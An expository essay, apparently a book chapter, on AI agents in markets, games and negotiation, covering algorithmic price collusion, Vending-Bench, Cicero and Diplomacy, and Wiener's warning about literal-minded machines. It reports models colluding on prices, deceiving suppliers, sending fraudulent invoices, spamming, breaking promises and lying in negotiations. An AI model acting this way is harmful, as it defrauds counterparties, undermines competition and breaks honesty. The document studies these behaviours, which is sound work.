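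Here α sets how fast the program learns and δ sets how much weight it gives the next period. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old entry is 4, the profit is 0.3 and the best entry for the next situation is 5. The new entry is 0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5), or about 4.16. The programs chose prices at random at first and gradually shifted to choosing the price with the highest entry.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain:

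Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what the firms earn in the equilibrium of a single round, and monopoly profit is what they would earn if one owner set both prices. If those figures are 20 and 30 and the firms earn 28.5, the gain is 8.5 of a possible 10, or 85 percent. The average gain was between 70 and 90 percent over a wide range of learning settings.

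High prices alone might only mean that the programs had failed to learn, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period and watched how the other responded. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its own price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. Prices then rose back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first program's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Most of the extra profit from high prices disappeared when the programs had no memory or gave little weight to future profit, as the theory predicts for players who cannot punish a price cut or who give little weight to future punishment.

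The programs had learned on their own the kind of threat that could keep Cournot's two firms at a low output. They still colluded when there were more sellers, but the gain fell to 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four.

At typical settings, the programs took about 850,000 periods to learn, or eight years if prices change every five minutes. Firms could train their programs in a simulator first, but that helps less than in Go, because much of what a pricing program learns works only with the rival it trained with, whereas a Go program keeps most of its skill against a new opponent. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals, the gain dropped from 85 to about 20 percent. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though not completely.

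Other learning methods often give different results. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) paired seven of them in a market for identical goods, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Of the 28 pairings, 25 ended near the competitive price. One method, which favours prices it has tried less often, kept prices close to the maximum when it played against itself. Q-learning was not among the seven, and Calvano's team had found that it still achieved a gain above 77 percent when the goods were identical. Simulations therefore show that pricing programs can learn to collude, but whether this happens depends heavily on the program.

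Evidence from real markets is harder to get, because firms rarely disclose their software. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and inferred when each had adopted a pricing program from sudden changes in its pricing. Adoption raised margins only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with only two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted a program. This pattern fits a loss of competition better than improved forecasting, which should also have helped stations without rivals. However, the researchers could not observe the programs directly.

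### Language models that set prices

A language model needs no long training in a particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each copy received both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. Both copies soon charged well above the competitive price.

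Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. One version repeated that the model should not undermine profitability, while another pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. The first led to higher prices, with total profits close to a monopoly's. Fish and colleagues then replaced the model's notes partway through with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the model set substantially higher prices than it had without the change. Fear of a price war, or at least text expressing that fear, was therefore part of the cause of the higher prices. An August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

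Prices also depend on how a firm connects the model to the market. Bichler's team found that models kept prices high when they saw the full price history and chose a single price each period. Models that received summaries of their own profits and only occasionally revised the probabilities of choosing different prices drifted towards the competitive price when they faced each other.

*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses how two sellers can end up colluding because they rely on the same model. Differences between the sellers seem to make collusion harder. In experiments reported in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), similar models raised prices 22 percent above the competitive level, compared with 10 percent when one was less patient than the other and 7 percent when they had unequal access to data. Adding competitors also broke up the collusion,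 but pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not, because one led and the other followed.

These experiments support part of the game theorists' claim. The theory of repeated games explains why a threat of retaliation can keep prices high. But as Bichler and colleagues point out, the theory allows many outcomes, from competitive to nearly monopolistic prices, and doesn't predict which one a given pair of learners will reach. An analyst has to run the programs to find out.

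### Running a shop

Setting one price is a small part of running a firm. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, built a simulated vending-machine business to test whether a language model could run all of it. In the first version, described in *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), the better models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong. In some, the model misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, then fell into "meltdown" loops from which it rarely recovered. These failures did not coincide with the model's memory filling up, so a lack of memory does not seem to have caused them.

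The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 and one simulated year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Suppliers may overcharge it or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, about 31 times its starting money.

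Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) shows that a newer model does not always earn more. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the $11,182 the earlier Opus 5 made, while GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428. All three new models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

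In a competitive version, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation. The three models tested in September did not collude, so collusion varies between models, as it does between pricing programs.

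Andon Labs and Anthropic also tried the idea with real goods. In *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model was good at finding suppliers of unusual items, but it lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a person in a blue blazer. Anthropic said it would not hire the model to run a vending business.

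In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the shopkeeper software for keeping track of customers and opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* notes that customers still manipulated the shopkeeper and legal problems remained. A related trial at the Wall Street Journal went much worse. The journalists persuaded the machine to give away its stock, and Futurism reports that it also bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

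The simulated customers of Vending-Bench respond to price, weather and season. Real customers also look for a shopkeeper's weaknesses, as the attackers did with KataGo, and they can stay away. In May 2026, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported favourably on an AI-run café in Stockholm two weeks after it opened. By September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) had relayed a report that another Andon Labs shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

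### Starting from nothing

Finding something to sell is harder for current models than managing a vending machine. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three leading models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 businesses lost money. The models had bank accounts, web hosting, card payments and email, and ran the businesses for 77 hours without human help. Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) reports that the rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. The models' ideas included a website for same-day funeral programmes and one called Santa Picked Up.

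| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It had calculated that doing nothing would give the highest profit, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data (新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026)). That was correct over 77 hours, since an idle business would have beaten all 15. Claude's businesses found some customers, who might have been worth more than the difference in losses in a year-long test. Few human founders make a profit in their first three days either, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model would build the best company.

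Models did worse in a test with fewer restrictions. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven models that each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done, before the organisers cancelled them. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them spam. Most of the models were deliberately idle for much of the time.

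### Why profit teaches slowly

A year on Vending-Bench takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and produces one final balance. That balance does not show whether a good result came from the supplier the model chose in March, the price it set in June or a warm summer. A game of Go also produces a single result after a long series of moves, but a Go program can play millions of games and average out the luck.

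Suppose a new purchasing policy adds $100 to a shop's yearly profit, while luck makes yearly profits vary with a standard deviation of $2,000. Measuring the difference with a standard error of $50 would take about 3,200 independent years under the old policy and 3,200 under the new one. A company with one shop could not collect that much data, but a simulator can provide it if its customers are realistic enough. A chain with thousands of similar shops could get something close to it in a single year.

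Those years would also have to be alike. In one experiment, Calvano's team let an extra competitor enter and leave the market at random, staying for an average of 1,000 or 10,000 periods. The profit gain fell below 60 percent, and the programs reached an equilibrium in fewer than 10 percent of the sessions, partly because they had a larger table to fill. Even this change was mild, because the same firm kept returning to the same market with the same customers. A real competitor may bring out a product that makes the old sales records useless, which was Wiener's complaint about economic statistics.

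A program that raises prices may record years of good profits before a court imposes a fine, and it could not have learned from those profits to expect one. Fish and colleagues quote an American antitrust official, Daniel Glad, who warned companies that "the model did it" is no defence. Since January 2026 California has explicitly banned the use of shared pricing algorithms as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade.

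Firms can give a machine quicker feedback by scoring it on today's sales, clicks or margins. This works best when today's decision has little effect on tomorrow's business, as with a single bid for advertising space. A shopkeeper scored on each day's margin would learn to refuse refunds, because the sales lost from angry customers show up only in later accounts. A firm can lengthen the scoring period to include those losses, but the machine then gets fewer results to learn from.

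## Diplomacy and games with several players

Go programs depend much less than pricing programs on the opponent they trained with. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, and in such games a machine can learn a strategy that is safe against any opponent by practising only against itself. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, states that certain self-play methods are guaranteed to find such a strategy in any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and a large enough network. KataGo's defeats show how far a practical program can fall short of that ideal. When a game rewards cooperation with people, the guarantee no longer holds, even with unlimited computing power. This matters for Wiener's claim because the parties in most wars, markets and negotiations have both shared and conflicting interests.

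### Learning from regret

One of the simplest methods with the guarantee is regret matching, in which a player keeps a running total, called a regret, for each move. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, give a rule that amounts to this:

new regret = old regret + what the move would have earned − what the player's mixture of moves earned on average

In the next round, the player chooses at random among the moves with positive regret, and each move's probability is proportional to its regret. If no move has positive regret, all moves are equally likely.

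Suppose Ann and Bob learn rock-paper-scissors this way, scoring 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Each group of three numbers in the table refers to rock, paper and scissors, in that order.

| Round | Ann's probabilities | Bob's probabilities | Ann plays | Bob plays | Ann's regrets afterwards | Bob's regrets afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | Rock | Paper | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, −1 |
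| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | Scissors | Paper | −3, −1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | ⅔, ⅓, 0 | Scissors | Rock | −2, 1, 1 | 2⅔, −⅓, −⅓ |
| 4 | 0, ½, ½ | 1, 0, 0 | | | | |

Bob plays paper in the first round. Rock would earn −1 against it, paper 0 and scissors 1. Ann's random mixture averages 0, so her regrets are those same three numbers, and she plays scissors next. After losing to scissors, Bob moves towards rock. By round 4 Ann has started to mix in paper, which beats rock.

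The players keep adjusting to each other and never settle on the equilibrium, which is to play each move a third of the time. But their averages over all the rounds approach it. After four rounds, Ann's averages are far off, at about 8 percent rock, 21 percent paper and 71 percent scissors. In the worst case, halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

To see why the averages converge, suppose Ann has won an average of v per round, and each player's largest regret, divided by the number of rounds, is 0.01. No single move would have earned Ann more than v + 0.01 per round against Bob's past play, so Bob's average mixture limits her to at most that amount. The same argument applies to Bob, and since his losses are her winnings, Ann's average mixture secures her at least v − 0.01 whatever he does. Both mixtures are therefore within 0.02 of the best possible guarantee. If Bob's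 losses were not Ann's winnings, we could not infer from his low regret what Ann can secure.

Poker programs extend the method to hidden cards by keeping separate regrets for each situation a player can tell apart from the others, such as holding two kings after the opponent has raised. In January 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker. Its successor Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, although the guarantee no longer applied. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues suggest that self-play was enough for Pluribus because poker gives players few opportunities to cooperate.

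### Two allies trained apart

Suppose two allied armies, A and B, want to capture a fort. One has to attack while the other supports it. The allies want the same thing, so each cell of the table shows a single payoff that both receive.

| | B attacks | B supports |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | 0 | 1 |
| A supports | 1 | 0 |

If both armies use regret matching, their first success fixes their roles. Suppose A attacks in the first round while B supports. Each then has a regret of 0.5 for the move it made and −0.5 for the other, so both repeat their moves from then on. If B is attacking and A supporting when they first succeed, they keep those roles instead.

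Now suppose two pairs train separately, and A learns to attack in the first pair while B learns to attack in the second. Each pair captures the fort every time. But if A from the first pair joins B from the second, both attack and they always fail, whereas two beginners choosing roles by coin toss would succeed half the time. More practice with their old partners prolongs the failure. After a thousand successes with those partners, the two need about a thousand failures together before either tries the other role.

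This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game. Even if such a game has several equilibria, a strategy from one does just as well against a strategy from another, so players trained separately lose nothing when they meet. In a game with many equilibria and shared interests, a player also has to know which equilibrium the others expect. People in Schelling's experiments could often match each other's choices without communicating because they shared a sense of what was obvious, but a machine that has only played itself has no access to such conventions.

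Just finding an equilibrium can also be very hard. Computers can do it efficiently for two-player zero-sum games, but results from 2005 and 2006 by Constantinos Daskalakis, Xi Chen and other computer scientists showed that in other games the problem is "PPAD-complete". This means it is roughly as hard as finding a dead end in a building full of one-way corridors, where each room has at most one entrance and one exit. You start in a room that has an exit but no entrance. Your path cannot loop, because that would require a room with two entrances, so it must reach a dead end. You can quickly work out where any one exit leads, but if each room is numbered with 100 binary digits, the building has about 10³⁰ rooms, and walking the path could take longer than the age of the universe.

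Nash's theorem similarly guarantees that an equilibrium exists without giving a quick way to find it. A method that quickly found equilibria in all games would also quickly solve every problem like the building, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. This result concerns the hardest cases, so equilibria may still be easy to find in particular games. But it weakens the case for using equilibria to predict behavior, because people are unlikely to reach one that no computer could find in a reasonable time.

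Zero-sum games with three or more players are in general no easier than two-player games that are not zero-sum. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who makes no decisions and receives the negative of the other two players' combined payoff. In some of these games, two players can also combine against a third, whose equilibrium strategy may then give that player no protection.

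### Diplomacy without messages

The board game Diplomacy, first sold in 1959, combines these difficulties. Seven players, each representing a European power, compete for 34 supply centres on a map with 75 locations. A player who controls 18 centres wins. Players write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move, support another unit (including another player's) or help carry an army across water. The game is zero-sum overall, but players need allies to make progress.

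Researchers began with a version called no-press, in which players cannot send messages. Even so, a player with 17 units and about 26 valid orders for each has roughly 10²⁴ combinations of orders to choose from. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA for this version without human games. On each turn, one neural network generates a limited number of promising combinations for every player, and a second estimates how good the resulting positions would be. Regret matching then finds an approximate equilibrium among these candidates.

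Good orders can be hard to find by chance. In one position, only two of Austria's possible combinations of orders prevent France from keeping a strong advantage, and a random choice would find one of them about once in a million tries. DORA therefore takes combinations it already rates highly, randomly changes the orders of a few neighbouring units, and adds the best result to its proposals if it is clearly better.

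DORA first learned a two-player variant, France against Austria. It averaged 87 percent of the points in 26 games against leading human players, or 78 percent after a statistical correction for luck. Like KataGo, DORA was vulnerable to a program trained specifically to beat it, which won about 90 percent of their games. But DORA had still reached superhuman strength at a two-player zero-sum game despite the enormous number of possible moves.

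The results were different in the full game. The researchers tested DORA against SearchBot, an earlier agent that had learned from human games, by having one copy of one agent play six copies of the other. Seven equally good players would average 14.3 percent each.

| One copy of | Against six copies of | Average score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
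| DORA, first training run | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA, first training run | 3.2% |
| Agent that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| DORA | Agent that started from human play | 2.2% |
| Agent that started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

The two training runs of DORA differed only in their random starting point. If the resulting players had differed only in skill, the better one should have scored above 14.3 percent when it played alone against copies of the other. Both scored well below that, so each must have learned ways of cooperating that the other did not share. In Diplomacy, an order to support a move does nothing unless it exactly matches that move.

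The agent that started from human play kept choosing among human-like orders while it learned to evaluate positions better. As a result, it played far better than SearchBot among SearchBots, though it still did badly among DORAs. A machine that has to work with people can therefore learn from human games which of many workable arrangements people use, whereas in Go those games were just a convenient source of early successes.

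### Cicero

The next step was to let the agents talk. Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues built at Meta, learned from 125,261 games played on the website webDiplomacy. About 40,000 of these included messages, nearly 13 million in total. Cicero has a language model to write messages and a separate planning program to choose moves. It works roughly as follows:

1. It predicts what each player will do, based on the board and the conversation so far.
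2. It chooses a good move for itself and a move it would like the other player to make.
3. The language model writes a message that fits these two moves.
4. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or give away too much.

The predictions combine what people usually do with what would benefit them. Each possible action gets a weight:

weight = probability in human play × e^(value of the action / λ)

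Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the predicted probability, and λ determines how closely the prediction follows human habits. Suppose people in an ally's position keep their word 80 percent of the time and attack 20 percent of the time, but attacking would raise the ally's expected score from 0.3 to 0.5. The predicted chance of an attack is about 23 percent with λ = 1 and about 65 percent with λ = 0.1. Cicero repeats the calculation because its predictions for the players affect one another. Its self-play training used a similar rule to avoid drifting into strange conventions. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) applies the same idea to the version without messages.

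Cicero's predictions of other players' moves depend on its conversations with them, because people usually act differently after different conversations. In one test, Cicero played France and offered to end a fight with England. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85 percent chance that the English fleet would withdraw, and it pulled back its own. When England replied that it could not trust France, Cicero predicted an attack with about 90 percent probability and attacked first. In a third case, England agreed only if France would leave two territories, and Cicero kept its armies there because leaving would have exposed it.

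Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know that one of their opponents was a machine. It averaged a score of 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. Each round of negotiation lasted only five minutes. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes, and they expected longer negotiations to be harder.

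They also describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talks to. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in 2024, citing a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack in the North Sea and then promised to defend England there. In *AI Agents Deceived Players to Reach Diplomacy Top 10%*, Cross (2026) repeats the charge that Cicero made promises it never intended to keep.

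Cicero's design explains how both descriptions can be partly right. It based its messages on the move it planned for the current turn, so a statement about that move usually matched its plan when Cicero sent it. But it made a new plan after every message, and it did not plan how to keep promises about later turns. For those turns, it imitated what a human player might intend. One filter also withheld messages that were likely to hurt Cicero's results, and another missed about a third of the messages that experts had marked as contradicting its plan. Whether this counts as lying depends on whether lying requires an intention to deceive.

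It is also unclear how much talking contributed to Cicero's success. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that Cicero can win most games but finds that people are still better at communication and persuasion. According to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Cicero was less deceptive and less persuasive than human players, and harder to persuade. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, attributes its strength to its choice of moves. People also lied to Cicero more once they recognised it as a machine. The league results may therefore overstate how well it would do against people who knew it was a machine, as they would in most real negotiations.

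### Language models at the board

Cicero took a lot of computing power to train and could only play Diplomacy. According to *DipLLM* (2025), which describes a language model adapted to the game, generating Cicero's practice games took up to 448 graphics processors. General-purpose language models don't need this training, but the early ones could barely play. In the tests for *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only three models could finish a simplified, single-player version of Diplomacy.

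By August 2025, Duffy, Paech and colleagues had language models playing full games of Diplomacy, including messages between players (*Democratizing Diplomacy*, 2025). Much of the improvement in their play came from a better description of the board, which listed every legal move and the nearest enemy units. Each model played France in 20 games, and a small model, Devstral-Small, played all six other countries. OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 did best. The game software still rejected 6 to 14 percent of the models' orders as invalid.

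The wording of the instructions also affected the results. Small models tended to leave their units where they were. Devstral-Small won 9 of 10 games instead of 3 when its instructions stressed that holding a position wasted a turn. A weakness in one of these tests may therefore come from the instructions rather than a lack of ability.

One comparison suggests that good relations can hurt a player's results. Other players remained friendly to o3 even when its army was large. In games with messages, o3 finished only slightly ahead of Kimi-K2, and the difference could easily have been chance. In games without messages, it finished 3.1 points ahead, with each point worth one supply centre. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies.

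They also tested persuasion. They started a game in which every other player considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A command from a fake administrator worked about as often as the best of these and shifted allegiances more than twice as far. All the targets were copies of one small model, Mistral-Small, which had received no instructions about such commands, so the test is weak evidence about how to persuade people, or even other models.

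The same caution applies to the whole ranking. A player facing six identical opponents has only one set of habits to learn, and those habits may be unlike anyone else's. *When Agents Lie* finds that some models treat a public announcement as a commitment while others treat it as non-binding, even though they all learned from a vast amount of human writing. The gap in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. The same model could be completely honest in one game and deceive almost every time in another, so a test of honesty in one game may not predict behaviour in the next.

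Other games of alliance and betrayal give similarly unstable results. John Nash and three other game theorists designed So Long Sucker in 1950 so that nobody can win without eventually betraying an ally. A LessWrong post, *So Long Sucker*, reports 162 games among four models in January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B won 67 percent of the short games and Google's Gemini 3 Flash won 9 percent, but Gemini won more of the longer games than GPT-OSS did.

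Newer models are better at deceiving as a team. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had models play Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which a few players secretly belong to an evil team and try to hide their leader. Patel found that the models could carry out elaborate joint bluffs and reason together to expose other players' bluffs, but their long-term strategy was still limited.

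### From the board to the bargaining table

At the end of a game of Diplomacy, the players count their supply centres. A business negotiation can also be scored if both sides know what they would do without a deal. If a seller could get $400,000 for a building elsewhere and a buyer would pay up to $500,000, a price of $440,000 gives the buyer 60 percent of the $100,000 gain.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, used this measure to compare GPT-5 with students at the end of a negotiation course at a leading American business school. GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the gain in 68 negotiations over the price of a property, though it was always the buyer, which may have contributed to its lead. In a second exercise, the two sides negotiated a job offer with several terms, and could create value by trading one term for another. The students, who had just had extra coaching for this, took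 53.8 percent of the gain in 40 negotiations, a lead small enough that it could have been due to chance.

In negotiations between models, models that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share, while those with better reputations took a smaller one. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue, because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. The model o4-mini-high lied at a rate of 6.4 percent in negotiations over several terms and 46.8 percent in those over price alone. Each negotiation was a single encounter, so models lost no future business by lying.

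Measuring only a negotiator's share of the gain leaves out much of what people want from a negotiation. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues organised a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations with one another. The researchers judged the agents on the value they gained for themselves, the total value of the deal, the other side's impression afterwards, and the number of turns it took to agree.

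Agents instructed to be warm left a better impression and reached more deals, but they got less from those deals than colder agents did. A company that negotiates once with a stranger might prefer the cold agent, while one that depends on the same supplier for years might prefer the warm one. Walmart has used negotiating software from Pactum since 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that would not be worth a human negotiator's time.

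Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which Claude models bought and sold real possessions on behalf of 69 employees. The models first interviewed the employees and then traded without consulting them again. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel trial markets, Claude Opus 4.5 traded for some people and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 for others. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12.

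The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, where 4 means fair to both sides, and the others rated theirs at 4.05. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their result with Opus and 11 preferred their result with Haiku. Price and satisfaction are both reasonable measures, but only price showed a clear difference here. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on sales or prices.

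An agent can also reach a deal that its user should have refused. In the five-party negotiations of *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), models without step-by-step reasoning often accepted offers below their own minimum, so their rate of agreement overstated how well they negotiated. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents represent a user faithfully, which includes protecting private information and asking for consent. The 17 models succeeded in 6 to 75 percent of cases, while a simple program with fixed rules succeeded in 92 percent. The rules of good conduct in this test were clear enough to write into a program, but the models did not follow them reliably.

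People can judge a mediator's work even though it has no side of its own to win for. Google DeepMind researchers tested a system that helps groups with different political opinions find a statement they can support. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, the system drafts many statements, predicts how each participant would rank them, and picks the winner of a simulated election. The participants then criticise the statement and the system revises it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports that the study's 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer and less biased. Many also moved towards a shared view.

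This is good evidence that a machine can learn a part of mediation where people's approval is a reasonable measure. But the participants were not giving up land, money or weapons, and nobody had to carry out what the group agreed. A government may approve of a draft treaty and still refuse to sign it, or sign it and later break it.

Tests closer to foreign policy do not declare a winner. *TradeWar* (2026), which has language models negotiate over trade, warns against using its simplified setting to recommend real policies. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, measures tendencies such as how often a model recommends escalation, and finds that they vary with the country the model is advising. It does not grade the recommendations as right or wrong. Grading them would require its designers to decide how much a concession is worth to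 each country, which negotiators themselves dispute.

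## Whether winning by the measure achieves the purpose

A measure of success that everyone accepts can still leave out something they all want, and this is harder to notice than a dispute between negotiators over what a concession is worth. Wiener warned about such omissions in *Science* in 1960, four years before he wrote that machines could take over any function with a clear measure.

### The monkey's paw

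In four works, Wiener retold a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A couple acquire a dried monkey's paw that grants three wishes, and the father wishes for £200. Soon a man from their son's factory tells them that their son has died in an accident and offers them £200 in sympathy. They wish their son back, hear a knock and use the last wish to send the ghost away. Wiener concluded that a magic wish comes true exactly as worded, whatever the person meant or should have wished for, and he expected learning machines to be just as literal.

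Wiener was thinking above all of war. A machine that learned from a war game would learn to win by that game's rules. Suppose a game awards 3 points for each enemy city destroyed and deducts 1 for each city lost at home. A policy that destroys 20 cities and loses 40 scores 20 points, while a truce scores nothing. Wiener wrote that the machine would accept even the extermination of its own side unless the programmer had made national survival part of the definition of victory. In 1961 he added in *Cybernetics* that people have prejudices and emotional compromises that let them call destruction victory, and that nobody should expect a machine to share them.

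His civilian example was a bottle factory run by a machine to maximize productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener thought the danger was greatest when the machine works indirectly and nobody can see how well it did until the end. People usually pursue a wish in stages, compare each stage with what they expected and turn back if something looks wrong. They can't do this with a machine that they can't inspect until it finishes. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first car that steered itself by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over.

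In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener had also distinguished two kinds of rule that can be built into a machine: constraints, which rigidly fix what it does, and preferences, which only make some behaviour more likely. He wrote that if the designers of a learning chess machine do not build in the rules of chess as constraints, the machine may turn without notice into one that does something else entirely.

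The same book compares a machine that cannot learn to the monkey's paw, which carries out instructions to the letter. It compares a learning machine to the djinnee in the bottle, who has no obligation to decide as his liberator would. By the 1960s Wiener was describing learning machines as literal-minded too, but the two dangers call for different precautions. Choosing a wish more carefully protects people from the paw, though it may not protect them from a djinnee, who can ignore even a perfectly worded request.

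### Samuel's refutation

Samuel answered Wiener's article in *Science* in September 1960 and called his reply a refutation. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

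Wiener and Samuel disagreed less than this suggests. Wiener granted in 1964 that, in one sense, the designer builds in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence. His bottle factory also behaves just as Samuel says a machine must, since the owner specified maximum production and the machine delivers it. But the owner also wanted something else and did not specify it. Samuel had similarly noted that his checkers program would have learned to lose its pieces skilfully if he had reversed the sign of one term.

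They differed over how reassuring this was. Samuel argued that the programmer is responsible, while Wiener asked whether the programmer can find out in time what the machine is doing. Wiener pointed out that switching off a machine is effective only if people know that the danger point has come, and a fast machine may pass that point before they have understood the first signs. Knowing the program's rules may not be enough to prevent this, since Samuel knew every rule in his program and it still beat him for a while.

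Samuel's argument is also weaker for today's machines than for his own. He chose the features of the checkers formula and the procedure for adjusting their weights. The developers of a language model choose the training data, the method and the score, but nobody writes rules by which the model derives one aim from another. Samuel was right that no will enters the machine from outside, but if the "subsidiary intentions" follow from billions of numbers adjusted in training, people have to discover them by experiment.

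### A factory with too many bottles

The bottle factory shows how a good measure can stop serving its purpose. Suppose each bottle costs $0.30 to make and sells for $0.50, and customers will buy up to 100,000 a month.

| Bottles made per month | Bottles sold | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 60,000 | $12,000 |
| 90,000 | 90,000 | $18,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | $20,000 |
| 150,000 | 100,000 | $5,000 |
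| 250,000 | 100,000 | −$25,000 |

A proxy measure is a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they really want. If the old machinery could make at most 90,000 bottles a month, production was a perfect proxy for profit. Every extra bottle added 20 cents of profit, and years of records would have shown no exception. A new machine that can make 250,000 bottles a month, set to make as many as possible, produces more than the owner can sell and loses $25,000 a month. An owner with $150,000 in reserve is bankrupt in six months, with 900,000 unsold bottles in the warehouse.

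The machine could reach outcomes that the factory had never been able to reach, and for those outcomes the proxy, though no worse than before, did not match the aim. Wiener made the general point in 1964, when he wrote that a partial view of human purposes had done little harm in the past because technical limits kept people from acting on it fully.

The owner could reward the machine for cash received minus cash spent, though it might then stop maintaining the building. Profit would be a worse measure, because accountants commonly record unsold goods as an asset at what they cost to make. The factory would therefore report a profit of $20,000 every month, however many bottles it made, until somebody wrote off the stock.

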